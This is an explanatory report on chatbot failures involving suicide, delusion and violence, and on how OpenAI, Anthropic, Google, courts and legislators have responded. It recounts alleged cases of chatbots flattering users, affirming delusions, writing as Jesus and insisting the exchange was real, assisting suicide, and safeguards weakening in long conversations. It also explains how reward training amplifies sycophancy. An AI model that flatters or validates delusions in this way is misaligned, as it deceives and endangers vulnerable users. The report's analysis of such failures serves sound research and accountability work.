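# How AI companies and governments have responded to chatbot failures involving suicide, delusion and violence

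## What goes wrong, and who can act

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known, ChatGPT from the US company OpenAI and Claude from its rival Anthropic, are general-purpose, so the same program that fixes a spreadsheet will also answer someone who writes that they want to die. Others, such as Character.AI, let users talk to invented characters. All of them run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Companies then train these models further to behave as assistants. Since 2024, families, users and state attorneys general have alleged that these products contributed to suicides, delusions and killings. In response, companies have changed their products, and governments have sued them and passed laws.

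### Three kinds of failure

A chatbot may encourage or assist suicide or self-harm. The family of 16-year-old Adam Raine alleges that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. The earlier death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III, who used Character.AI, led to similar accusations.

A chatbot may also reinforce delusions, which are beliefs that contrary evidence does not change. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics with a chatbot, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet.

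The remaining cases involve violence against others, and the accusation may concern the chatbot's responses or its maker's failure to report warning signs. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* describes a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and drew up a plan to murder him. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI banned the attacker's account months before the 2026 shooting in British Columbia but did not alert police.

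Some cases fall into more than one group. Among the 19 users whose chat logs Moore and colleagues studied, one came to believe that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, wrote about killing its employees, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Across the logs, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of suicidal messages, but discouraged violence after only 16.7% of violent ones. Most of the chats used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers sought out people who had come to harm, so the figures are weak evidence about ordinary users.

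### Why people in crisis talk to chatbots

People use general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026), a nationally representative survey of 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21, found that 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. The 2026 figure is close to the share who had received professional counselling. Of those who had asked a chatbot, 63% had told no one. For some of them, the company that runs the chatbot may be the only party able to notice a crisis.

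Because ChatGPT has so many users, even a small percentage in possible crisis amounts to a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that these shares represent about 1.2 million and 560,000 people a week, out of more than 800 million users. OpenAI cautions that such rare conversations are hard to measure and that its estimates may change significantly.

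A chatbot that refused to discuss any of this would also fail people. Moore and colleagues cite evidence that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients, and a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. In *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*, however, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) found that 39% of the US adults they surveyed thought chatbots do more to hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought the opposite and 27% were unsure.

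### Three technical causes

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Part of it comes from the late stages of training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals can include users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI thinks these ratings probably contributed to the excessive flattery that led it to withdraw an April 2025 update of GPT-4o within days.

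Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition under which this stage of training pushes a model towards endorsing a user's belief. It does so if, among the answers the model might give before this stage, those that endorse the belief earn a higher average reward than those that do not. The training then magnifies the raters' bias towards agreement in the model. As a remedy, the paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward.

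How strongly raters favour agreeable answers is less clear than is usually suggested. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded 41,783 examples from three collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable answer by small margins (10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points), often in cases where the user was right. But when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public rating site, favoured the more validating answer by 23.4 points. Evidence is also mixed on whether models tend to agree with users before they are trained on preferences. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found the tendency in models without such training and a later attempt that failed to reproduce the result on OpenAI's models. Training on approval looks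 like a cause of the tendency, but probably only a partial one.

OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its safeguards can also weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that breaks its own rules. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by replaying real chat histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions and having newer models write the next reply. When the models were given 350 more of the earlier messages, they failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%.

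Imitation may help explain why delusional replies become more common as conversations get longer. A model builds each reply on everything earlier in the conversation, so a long run of romantic or delusional exchanges becomes a pattern to continue. Imitation cannot be the whole explanation, because the increase remained after the researchers controlled for the number of delusional replies already in the conversation.

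Many chatbots store notes about a user and insert them into later chats, so a theme can carry over even when the user opens a new chat. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before a question and found that inappropriate agreement rose by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. Because the users were synthetic, the experiment shows how sensitive models are to such notes but not how often the problem arises in practice. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links memory profiles to more agreement, though not in every model.

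Memory can carry corrections into later chats as well as mistakes. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that, in tests of one memory system on moral questions, later sycophancy was 15.7% when the assistant had pushed back against the user's error in the earlier chat, compared with 24.8% when it had supported the error. OpenAI now uses the same property for safety, and its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short, temporary notes that carry earlier warning signs into later chats.

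### Where someone can intervene

An AI company can first intervene during training, which shapes how the model replies. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. Training the model to reply well helps every user and doesn't require anyone else to read the conversation.

In the product built around the model, the company can display a hotline number, suggest a break, pass a sensitive conversation to a safer model, or block a reply before the user sees it.

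The next step is automated detection, which relies mainly on classifiers, programs that score messages or conversations for signs of a given risk and flag those above a threshold. Some classifiers trigger an immediate block, while others send the conversation to human review. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained staff then read the conversation in context and may dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case.

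After review, the company may alert a parent who has linked accounts with a teenager, or a trusted contact whom an adult user has named in advance. OpenAI aims to review trusted-contact cases in under an hour and leaves chat details out of the alert (*Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, 2026). Its standard for notifying police is an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Each of these notices reduces the user's privacy. People expect privacy when they disclose suicidal thoughts, but effective prevention often requires sharing what they disclosed (*AI and Suicide Prevention*, 2026).

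Courts, regulators and legislatures act last and from outside the company. They rarely intervene during a conversation, but they can change what a company does at every earlier point, and a statute can make a voluntary step mandatory. This pressure has grown quickly. Moore and colleagues note that 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers in December 2025 to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". By the autumn of 2026, eight US states were suing OpenAI, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* (2026). In October, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more private lawsuits, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

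Human review and notifying outside parties both depend on detecting who is at risk. A false positive flags someone who is not at risk, and a false negative misses someone who is. Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more people in danger but also raises more false alarms, so a company has to choose how much of one error to accept to reduce the other.

The choice is hard because of the base rate, meaning how common a condition is among all users. When the base rate is very low, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms, because people who are not at risk far outnumber those who are. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease. Moore and colleagues had this problem with their own logs. Their software flagged 133 messages as expressing violent thoughts, and two researchers who read them all confirmed 82. Those logs came from people who had already come to harm, so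 the same software would probably do worse on ordinary traffic.

Human reviewers can dismiss false positives, but they can't correct false negatives because they never see those conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how severe a message was. A false alarm is a small annoyance if it only brings up a hotline number, but it could do serious harm if it sends police to someone already frightened or confused.

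### What it means for a measure to work

The improvements that companies and researchers report are mostly better replies on tests. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 model at 91% compliance with the behaviour it wanted, up from 77% for the previous version. Such tests are repeatable and let a company find faults before release, but the overall score can improve while the most dangerous failure remains as common as before. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots. Stating the user's age and instructing the chatbot to focus on safety cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, but the rate of failure to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%.

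Test results can also make a product look safer than it is. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on the conversation histories in *DelusionEval*, 50.3% of its replies showed delusional behaviour, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts, most of which came from the same model. Part of the gap arises because the researchers chose harmful conversations. Part may come from memory and hidden instructions in the live product, which the test did not reproduce. The researchers caution against treating a strong score as evidence that a model is clinically safe.

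Fewer bad replies in real use would be stronger evidence than better results in simulations. OpenAI estimated that its safeguards and updated model had reduced undesired replies about suicide and self-harm by 65% in actual ChatGPT traffic. But OpenAI defined the desired behaviour, found the conversations and did the counting itself, and the estimate may omit conversations that its detectors missed. The standard is also uncertain, because the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Users' approval can't replace measurements of the replies themselves. In the RAND survey, 92% of young people who had sought advice from a chatbot called it helpful, but the researchers warn that this may reflect flattery.

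The public cares about fewer deaths and injuries, but neither of OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 announcements about sensitive conversations includes figures for either. Such figures would be hard to get. A company seldom learns what happened after a user closed the app, a suicide usually has several causes, and a fall in deaths after a product change could have come from something else. A fair comparison would need to follow similar users with and without the change for long enough to count rare events. As a first step, Moore and colleagues propose that companies share anonymised records of confirmed harms and borderline cases with independent researchers and public health authorities.

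## How ChatGPT and Claude were changed to handle suicidal users

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August. They allege that he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and later told it that he wanted to die, and that it gave him information about methods and offered to help write a suicide note. They also allege that ChatGPT urged him not to leave a sign after he wrote that he wanted someone to find one and stop him.

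The Raines also allege in their complaint that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. ChatGPT gave him helpline numbers, but his parents say no safeguard ended the conversations or alerted them. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had encouraged the teenager to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. If the family's figures are right, OpenAI's software detected much of the danger, but very little was done in response.

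### OpenAI's changes in the autumn of 2025

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post admitting that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. The post mentioned "recent heartbreaking cases" without naming anyone. ChatGPT already referred suicidal users to the 988 helpline in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom and an international directory of helplines elsewhere. OpenAI promised more local resources and one-click access to emergency services, and said it was adjusting the classifiers that had let through replies they should have blocked. It was also exploring a network of licensed therapists whom users could reach through ChatGPT. It did not report users at risk of suicide to the police, because it considered conversations with ChatGPT uniquely private.

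A week later, OpenAI said it had begun routing some conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models such as GPT-5-thinking, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). Reasoning models work through intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI argued that this helps them apply safety guidelines, but routing only helps if the software detects the distress.

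OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), which reports safety test results, gives some support for the switch. In difficult conversations about suicidal intent, GPT-5-thinking, a reasoning model, followed OpenAI's rules 95.9% of the time, compared with 89.3% for the default model of August 2025. But it did worse on emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot, scoring 81.2% compared with 98.6% for the default model after an October update.

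The 3 October update changed the default model itself. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped by writing ideal replies, analysing the model's answers and rating their safety. OpenAI turned its policies into detailed guides to good and bad replies, which it calls taxonomies, and used them to train and score the model. Under these guides, the model should respond to a suicidal user with empathy, give no instructions for suicide, and direct the person to professional help or a crisis line. It should also watch for indirect signs of risk. When users rely on it emotionally, it should encourage contact with other people. In OpenAI's example, a user says they prefer talking to AI. ChatGPT answers that it is there to add to the good things people give, and asks what makes talking to it feel easier.

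### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking. It also estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and some people are in both groups.

Even a low error rate can substantially change estimates this small. If the true share were 0.15% and the detector wrongly flagged one in every thousand of the other users, it would add about 800,000 people to the count.

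To find out whether the October update had improved ChatGPT's replies, the company used three methods.

| Measurement | Compared with | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undesired replies in live traffic (estimate) | August version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer | about 80% fewer |
| Undesired replies as judged by clinicians | GPT-4o | 52% fewer (630 replies) | 42% fewer (507 replies) |
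| Replies that met the standard in an automated test | August version of GPT-5 | 91%, up from 77% | 97%, up from 50% |

All three results point in the same direction, and the clinicians' ratings matter most because they don't depend on software grading. But those ratings used the older GPT-4o as their baseline, so their percentages don't directly confirm the other two rows. In response to the weakness it had admitted in August, OpenAI also built a set of long conversations that it expected to go wrong. It estimated that its latest models remained more than 95% reliable on them.

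A score of 97% means only that the model follows OpenAI's written standard closely. Any given psychiatrist might be satisfied with fewer of its replies, since the clinicians disagreed with one another in roughly a quarter of cases.

The standard may also be lower than the announcement suggests. OpenAI described the automated scores as compliance with "desired behavior", but its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, has almost identical figures for emotional reliance (0.507 and 0.976) under a measure called "not_unsafe". For that measure, other language models check only that a reply contains nothing the company's policy forbids, so a cold or unhelpful reply can pass.

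### Trusted contact and the newer models

In 2026 OpenAI had ChatGPT start carrying temporary safety notes between conversations, to help it notice warning signs that build up over time. According to the news site NeuronFeed, OpenAI's internal tests showed that safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% across several chats and by 50% in long single conversations. The notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably pass mistakes into later chats.

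Trusted contact, which OpenAI began to roll out on 7 May 2026, lets adult users choose another adult whom OpenAI can alert if they seem to be at serious risk of self-harm. The user names one person in ChatGPT's settings, and that person has a week to accept. If the monitoring software detects a serious risk, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then reads the case. If they also see a serious risk, OpenAI sends the contact a short email, text message or app notification to tell them that self-harm came up in a worrying way and ask them to check in, with a link to advice on how to do so. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

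OpenAI bases the feature on evidence that social connection protects against suicide, and the head of the American Psychological Association endorsed its approach. It was the first of these changes to address, for adults, the central allegation in the Raine complaint, that the software detected a crisis but alerted nobody. But it only helps people who have someone to name and set it up before they need it, which the most isolated users may be least likely to do. Telling users before their contact is alerted respects their autonomy but might prompt some to stop writing or close the app. OpenAI's announcement includes no data on how often either happens, which is understandable for a launch but leaves the feature's value unknown.

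Parts of ChatGPT improved at different times. In July 2026 OpenAI published tests in which it converted difficult prompts into speech. On self-harm, the older voice mode scored 0.72 out of 1 and its replacement scored 0.98. Text and voice scores come from different tests, but people who spoke to ChatGPT in early 2026 may have had much weaker protection than people who typed.

Newer models have not always been safer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, includes a deliberately hard test that scores a model over a whole conversation. Another program plays a user in distress and adapts to the model's replies, which can expose failures that a fixed script would miss. On self-harm, the share of replies that complied with policy had risen from 81.6% for GPT-5.3 Instant to 96.7% for the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. The new GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1%, so the rate of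 violations tripled in one update, from 3.3% to 9.9%. Scores on the company's ordinary self-harm test barely changed (93.7% and 93.4%), so that test alone would not have revealed the decline.

OpenAI called the fall statistically significant but released the model anyway, saying that experiments with live users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. Those experiments offer limited reassurance. The company had explained in its GPT-5.1 card that they are small, undesired replies are rare and the results have wide error bars. Suppose each version of the model handles a million messages in an experiment. At the rate OpenAI estimated in 2025, about 500 of them would show suicidal thinking. If 2% of the replies to those were bad under the old model and 4% under the new one, the company would be comparing 10 bad replies with 20, a difference too small to rule out chance.

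OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent. But the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna performed about as well as their GPT-5.6 counterparts on the simulated conversations, which suggests that they had not reversed the decline since June.

### Anthropic's approach for Claude

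Anthropic also combines training with product features. During training, it rewards Claude for appropriate replies about suicide, using human feedback and the company's description of the character Claude should have. On Claude.ai, its consumer service, it adds a system prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives before each conversation.

A separate classifier scans active Claude conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts and, when it finds them, triggers a banner offering a call, text or online chat with a trained person. ThroughLine, a company that maintains a verified network of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts for the user's location. Anthropic also shows the banner to people who ask how to help someone else in distress, and to those writing fiction that centres on suicide. Showing it this widely guarantees false alarms. Anthropic's *Crisis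 Helpline Support in Claude* acknowledges this and says that an unneeded offer of support is better than a missed chance to help.

The banner doesn't affect users' accounts, and they can dismiss it. It also links to a safety plan from the nonprofit Koko, which takes about five minutes to complete and lists a person's warning signs, ways of coping and people to contact. Anthropic does not send conversations to Koko or to the helplines. After the banner appears, it isn't shown again for about two hours. This avoids nagging users, but if a crisis deepens in that time, they depend on what Claude writes.

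Anthropic's protocol has no equivalent of OpenAI's trusted contact feature. The company has internal procedures for assessing how specific and imminent a suicide risk is when a user or an outside party reports a concern, but the banner leaves it to the user to decide whether to seek help. This protects privacy better than OpenAI's approach but does less for someone who ignores the banner.

In December 2025 Anthropic published three sets of test scores. In the first, which used single messages, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of messages involving clear risk and refused 0.075% of harmless requests, such as questions about suicide prevention research. The second used whole conversations and checked, among other things, whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing. Opus 4.5 handled 86% of these conversations appropriately and the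 smaller Sonnet 4.5 handled 78%, compared with 56% for the older Opus 4.1.

Opus 4.1 had scored 97.2% on single messages but mishandled almost half of the longer scenarios, so testing it only on single messages would have made the problem look nearly solved.

For the third test, Anthropic took real conversations about mental health struggles that users had shared as feedback, and had the newer models continue them from the middle. Many of these conversations were with older, less careful versions of Claude. Models tend to continue the pattern of a conversation, so this is harder than replying well from the start. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and Opus 4.1 36%. Of the three tests, this one most resembles the failure alleged in the Raine case, where the conversation had been going wrong for a long time.

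Claude has not improved steadily since then. In June 2026 Anthropic reported some regressions in how Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 responded to discussions of suicide and self-harm, and said that changes to the Claude.ai system prompt had largely fixed them. A system prompt can be changed quickly, but this one protects only people who use Anthropic's own service, because other companies that build products on the same models write their own instructions. The system card for Mythos 5.1, from September, reports mixed results across safety tests. Anthropic found that the model responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, but performed about as well as Mythos 5 in conversations of several turns.

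### Why the scores are hard to compare

Claude's 86% and ChatGPT's 90.1% are not directly comparable. Anthropic's figure is the share of scenarios that Claude handled appropriately, while OpenAI's is the share of individual replies that broke no rule. If one reply in ten breaks a rule and failures are independent, about 65% of ten-reply conversations will contain at least one failure. Real failures probably cluster in the same conversations, which would make that percentage lower, but scoring by reply would still give a better result than scoring by conversation for the same behaviour.

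The companies also use different criteria. In its multi-turn test, Anthropic penalises Claude for refusing too much as well as for revealing too much. OpenAI leaves helpfulness out of its main safety score and measures it separately. Each company picks its own difficult cases, and OpenAI deliberately chooses ones its existing models handle badly, so a lower score may reflect a harder test.

The tests mostly examine the model alone. Anthropic ran its December tests without the system prompt, and OpenAI runs its standard tests without the surrounding safeguards. This helps developers check whether the model itself is sound, but shows little about how well the classifier, the banner or the trusted-contact alert work. Anthropic's protocol states that the company regularly evaluates its detection systems, but doesn't give the share of suicidal users they miss. OpenAI estimates how common suicidal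 conversations are among its users, but Anthropic's December post includes no such estimate.

### How far to trust the companies' evidence

Both companies write the tests, choose the standard and grade the answers, usually with another AI model, and both have an interest in good results. Still, both published declines in their own scores in 2026 that they could have left out, and OpenAI's clinicians provide a partial outside check. The bigger problem is that the measurements change. OpenAI scored the same two versions of GPT-5 on self-harm in two system cards published sixteen days apart.

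| Version of the default model | Suicidal intent, card of 27 October 2025 | Suicidal intent, card of 12 November 2025 | Requests for instructions, 27 October | Requests for instructions, 12 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.805 | 0.858 |
| October 2025 | 0.933 | 0.893 | 0.890 | 0.943 |

In the first card, the October update appears to have cut unsafe replies about suicidal intent by nearly half. The second card no longer shows that improvement, though it still shows the one for requests for instructions. OpenAI had warned in the October card that its new tests might change, and it says in later cards that scores from different cards are generally not comparable. In December, it combined the two categories into a single self-harm score in its card for GPT-5.2. There are good reasons to revise a test, since it can become too easy for newer models and graders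 make mistakes, but these changes mean that nobody outside the company can reliably compare the model Adam Raine used with the one available today.

OpenAI's main reply to such criticism is that dangerous conversations are too rare to measure well in live traffic, so it has to rely on difficult tests written in advance. This is a fair argument for having the tests, as the worked example of 10 bad replies against 20 shows, but a less convincing reason for knowing so little about real use. Conversations about suicide are a small percentage of the total, but they involve 1.2 million people a week, so OpenAI could follow a large number of them over a few months. It says it continues to measure undesired replies after each launch to get more precise estimates.

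Anthropic instead stresses that users' intentions are often ambiguous and the right reply is not always clear. It has committed to publishing its methods and results. Neither company, in its account of these safeguards, reports what happened to users afterwards. Figures on how many people contacted a helpline from the banner, or how many trusted contacts reached the user in time, would show whether people use the safeguards, though they would not prove that a safeguard had prevented a death. Anthropic notes evidence from studies that crisis counselling reduces distress, so a count of users who reached a counsellor would be useful.

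### What later lawsuits can reveal

If the safeguards work, fewer lawsuits should concern conversations that took place after the companies introduced them. The date of the conversations matters more than the date of the lawsuit, because families often sue long after a death. In June 2026 the mother of Alice Carrier, a 24-year-old from Montreal, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. Carrier had confided in ChatGPT on the night she died, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*. She died in July 2025, before OpenAI began routing sensitive conversations, before the October update and ten months before trusted contact existed. If the allegations are true, they add to the evidence of how badly the earlier product could fail, but they don't show whether the current one is safer.

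Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old from Colorado, died in late October or early November 2025, weeks after OpenAI had updated its default model. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued in January 2026, alleging that ChatGPT romanticised death in its conversations with him. According to the complaint, he was using GPT-4o, which OpenAI still offered to paying customers. The update did not directly help people who chose an older model. They depended on software meant to detect distress and route the conversation elsewhere, and the complaint raises the question of whether it did.

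So the lawsuits don't show whether the improvement OpenAI reports is real. To judge that from the lawsuits, a court or researcher would need the companies' records of which model wrote each reply, whether a classifier flagged the conversation and what the product did next. Lawsuits also come months after the deaths. The Raines sued four months after their son died, and Carrier's mother sued eleven months after her daughter died, so complaints about the models released in the summer of 2026 may not appear until well into 2027.

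## How companies responded to chatbots that reinforce delusions

A delusion is often harder to spot in a chat than suicidal intent, because the conversation can look like an ordinary one about religion, physics or a bad marriage. The chatbot can do harm just by agreeing. OpenAI faced this problem publicly in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time, and withdrew the update within days.

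### The April 2025 update

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into a new model. The April version combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it also supported outright delusions.

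Before release, OpenAI put the model through automated tests of its abilities, safety tests aimed mostly at malicious users, hands-on testing by staff and a trial with a small number of users. None of these specifically measured sycophancy. The automated results looked good and the trial users liked the model, but some staff testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this "the wrong call". Both the trial and the model's training relied partly on whether users liked the replies, so an overly agreeable model would do well in both.

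OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy, but no test in its release process checked whether its models followed it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave, has a whole section against sycophancy.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

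OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality problems block a launch even when other metrics are good. It also said it would give more weight to staff testers, try an optional early testing phase and publish the known limitations of small updates. These checks might well have stopped the April version. But the rollback returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and some of the most serious allegations concern conversations from before the update or long after it. If those allegations are true, the April update worsened a problem that the model already had.

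### Retiring GPT-4o

OpenAI first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in August 2025. VentureBeat reported that users organised under the hashtag #Keep4o and argued that the older model's tone and emotional responsiveness made it uniquely valuable for personal support. OpenAI soon brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it was doing so because newer models now let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That percentage probably understates the model's appeal, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers. The announcement doesn't mention delusions or lawsuits.

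Users had two weeks' notice. Some planned demonstrations at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", but OpenAI went ahead with it.

### How a conversation can strengthen a delusion

Michael Lines, a 34-year-old Californian with bipolar disorder, sued OpenAI on 1 July 2026 over his conversations with GPT-4o in early 2025. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) quotes many of them with dates, so readers can follow the alleged process step by step.

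Lines had used ChatGPT since 2023, mostly for everyday questions about meals, weightlifting and the stock market. In the autumn of 2024 he told it about his diagnosis and medication. In February 2025 he had a manic episode on a flight, and the crew diverted the plane. On 1 March he himself suggested to ChatGPT that he was the "son of man", a biblical title for Jesus. He wrote that he believed this, but also that he could not really bring himself to believe it.

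GPT-4o affirmed the idea, suggesting that he might have a spiritual calling and comparing his isolation to Jesus's time in the wilderness. When Lines worried that he was "in a crazy delusion", the model answered that Moses, John the Baptist and Jesus had all had doubts too. This reply treated his doubt, which could have protected him, as evidence for the belief.

When Lines mentioned that American Express had recorded his call, GPT-4o explained that financial companies routinely record calls, but then asked whether institutions might be reacting to something divine in him. It told him to watch for patterns. Anyone who looks for strange reactions from other people will find some, and Lines could bring each one back to the chat as further proof.

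ChatGPT's memory feature was on by default, and Lines left it on. He alleges that it collected details of his health, family and beliefs, and that the model used them to write replies that would resonate with him. In April, after he had been in hospital, the model brought up earlier conversations and again described him as divine. The quoted messages don't show how much of this came from stored notes and how much from earlier text in the same chat, but either would cause the theme to continue.

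Lines alleges that by late March GPT-4o was writing as Jesus and promising to appear to him in person. When nobody came, he accused it of breaking its promise, and it apologized at length, still writing as Jesus. On another occasion he wrote that the exchange was "GPT manipulation", and the model argued that the exchange was real. He attempted suicide at the end of March and spent almost two weeks in hospital.

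OpenAI responded to the suit by saying that its models encourage users to seek help in the real world, according to Dunya News' *California man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT worsened his mental illness* (2026). Lines's own account partly supports this. InternetUA's *ChatGPT переконував чоловіка, що він Ісус* (2026), which summarises an Ars Technica report, says that the model advised him to get professional help in some chats but continued to confirm his delusions in others. Such advice may do little if a later chat contradicts it.

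### The Soelberg and Gavalas cases

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Old Greenwich, Connecticut. He had talked to ChatGPT for hundreds of hours over several months. Both estates sued in December. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports allegations that ChatGPT told Soelberg he was not crazy, that someone had put computer chips in his brain, and that people he knew were trying to kill him. Soelberg's estate alleges that ChatGPT eventually convinced him his mother was one of them.

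The Adams estate's complaint draws on conversations that Soelberg posted on social media. These are direct evidence of what the chatbot wrote, but Soelberg chose which ones to post, and the full record might look better or worse for OpenAI.

OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause the suit by Soelberg's estate because a suit over his mother's death was already before a state court. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He reasoned that deciding whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that led to the mother's death would not necessarily settle whether it did so in a way that led to Soelberg's suicide, and that OpenAI's knowledge of the two risks might also differ. The ruling lets both cases continue but doesn't decide whether the allegations are true.

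Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, was going through a divorce when he turned to Google's chatbot Gemini for comfort and to talk about video games. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026. The suit alleges that Gavalas used a voice version of Gemini, came to see it as his wife, and believed that it was conscious and trapped in a warehouse near Miami's airport (O'Brien, 2026, *Google Gemini was a deadly ‘AI wife’ for this 36-year-old*). Gemini also allegedly convinced him that federal agents were investigating him and that his father was a foreign intelligence asset (ABA Journal, *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*).

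In late September 2025 Gavalas went to the area around the airport with knives and tactical gear to intercept a truck, which never appeared. Like Lines, he apparently kept believing the story after an event that should have discredited it. He died by suicide a few days later. His father alleges that Gemini encouraged him to see death as a way to join it in another universe.

Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline. If that is right, two standard safety measures did not prevent his death. Reminding a user that he is talking to an AI may help if he thinks he is talking to Jesus, but it does not contradict Gavalas's alleged belief that he was married to a conscious AI. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said it was unclear whether Google's human reviewers saw the most alarming conversations.

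In May 2026 Google asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the family's claims are about what the chatbot said, not how Google designed it, and that applying product liability law to ideas and their expression would raise difficult free speech questions, according to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026).

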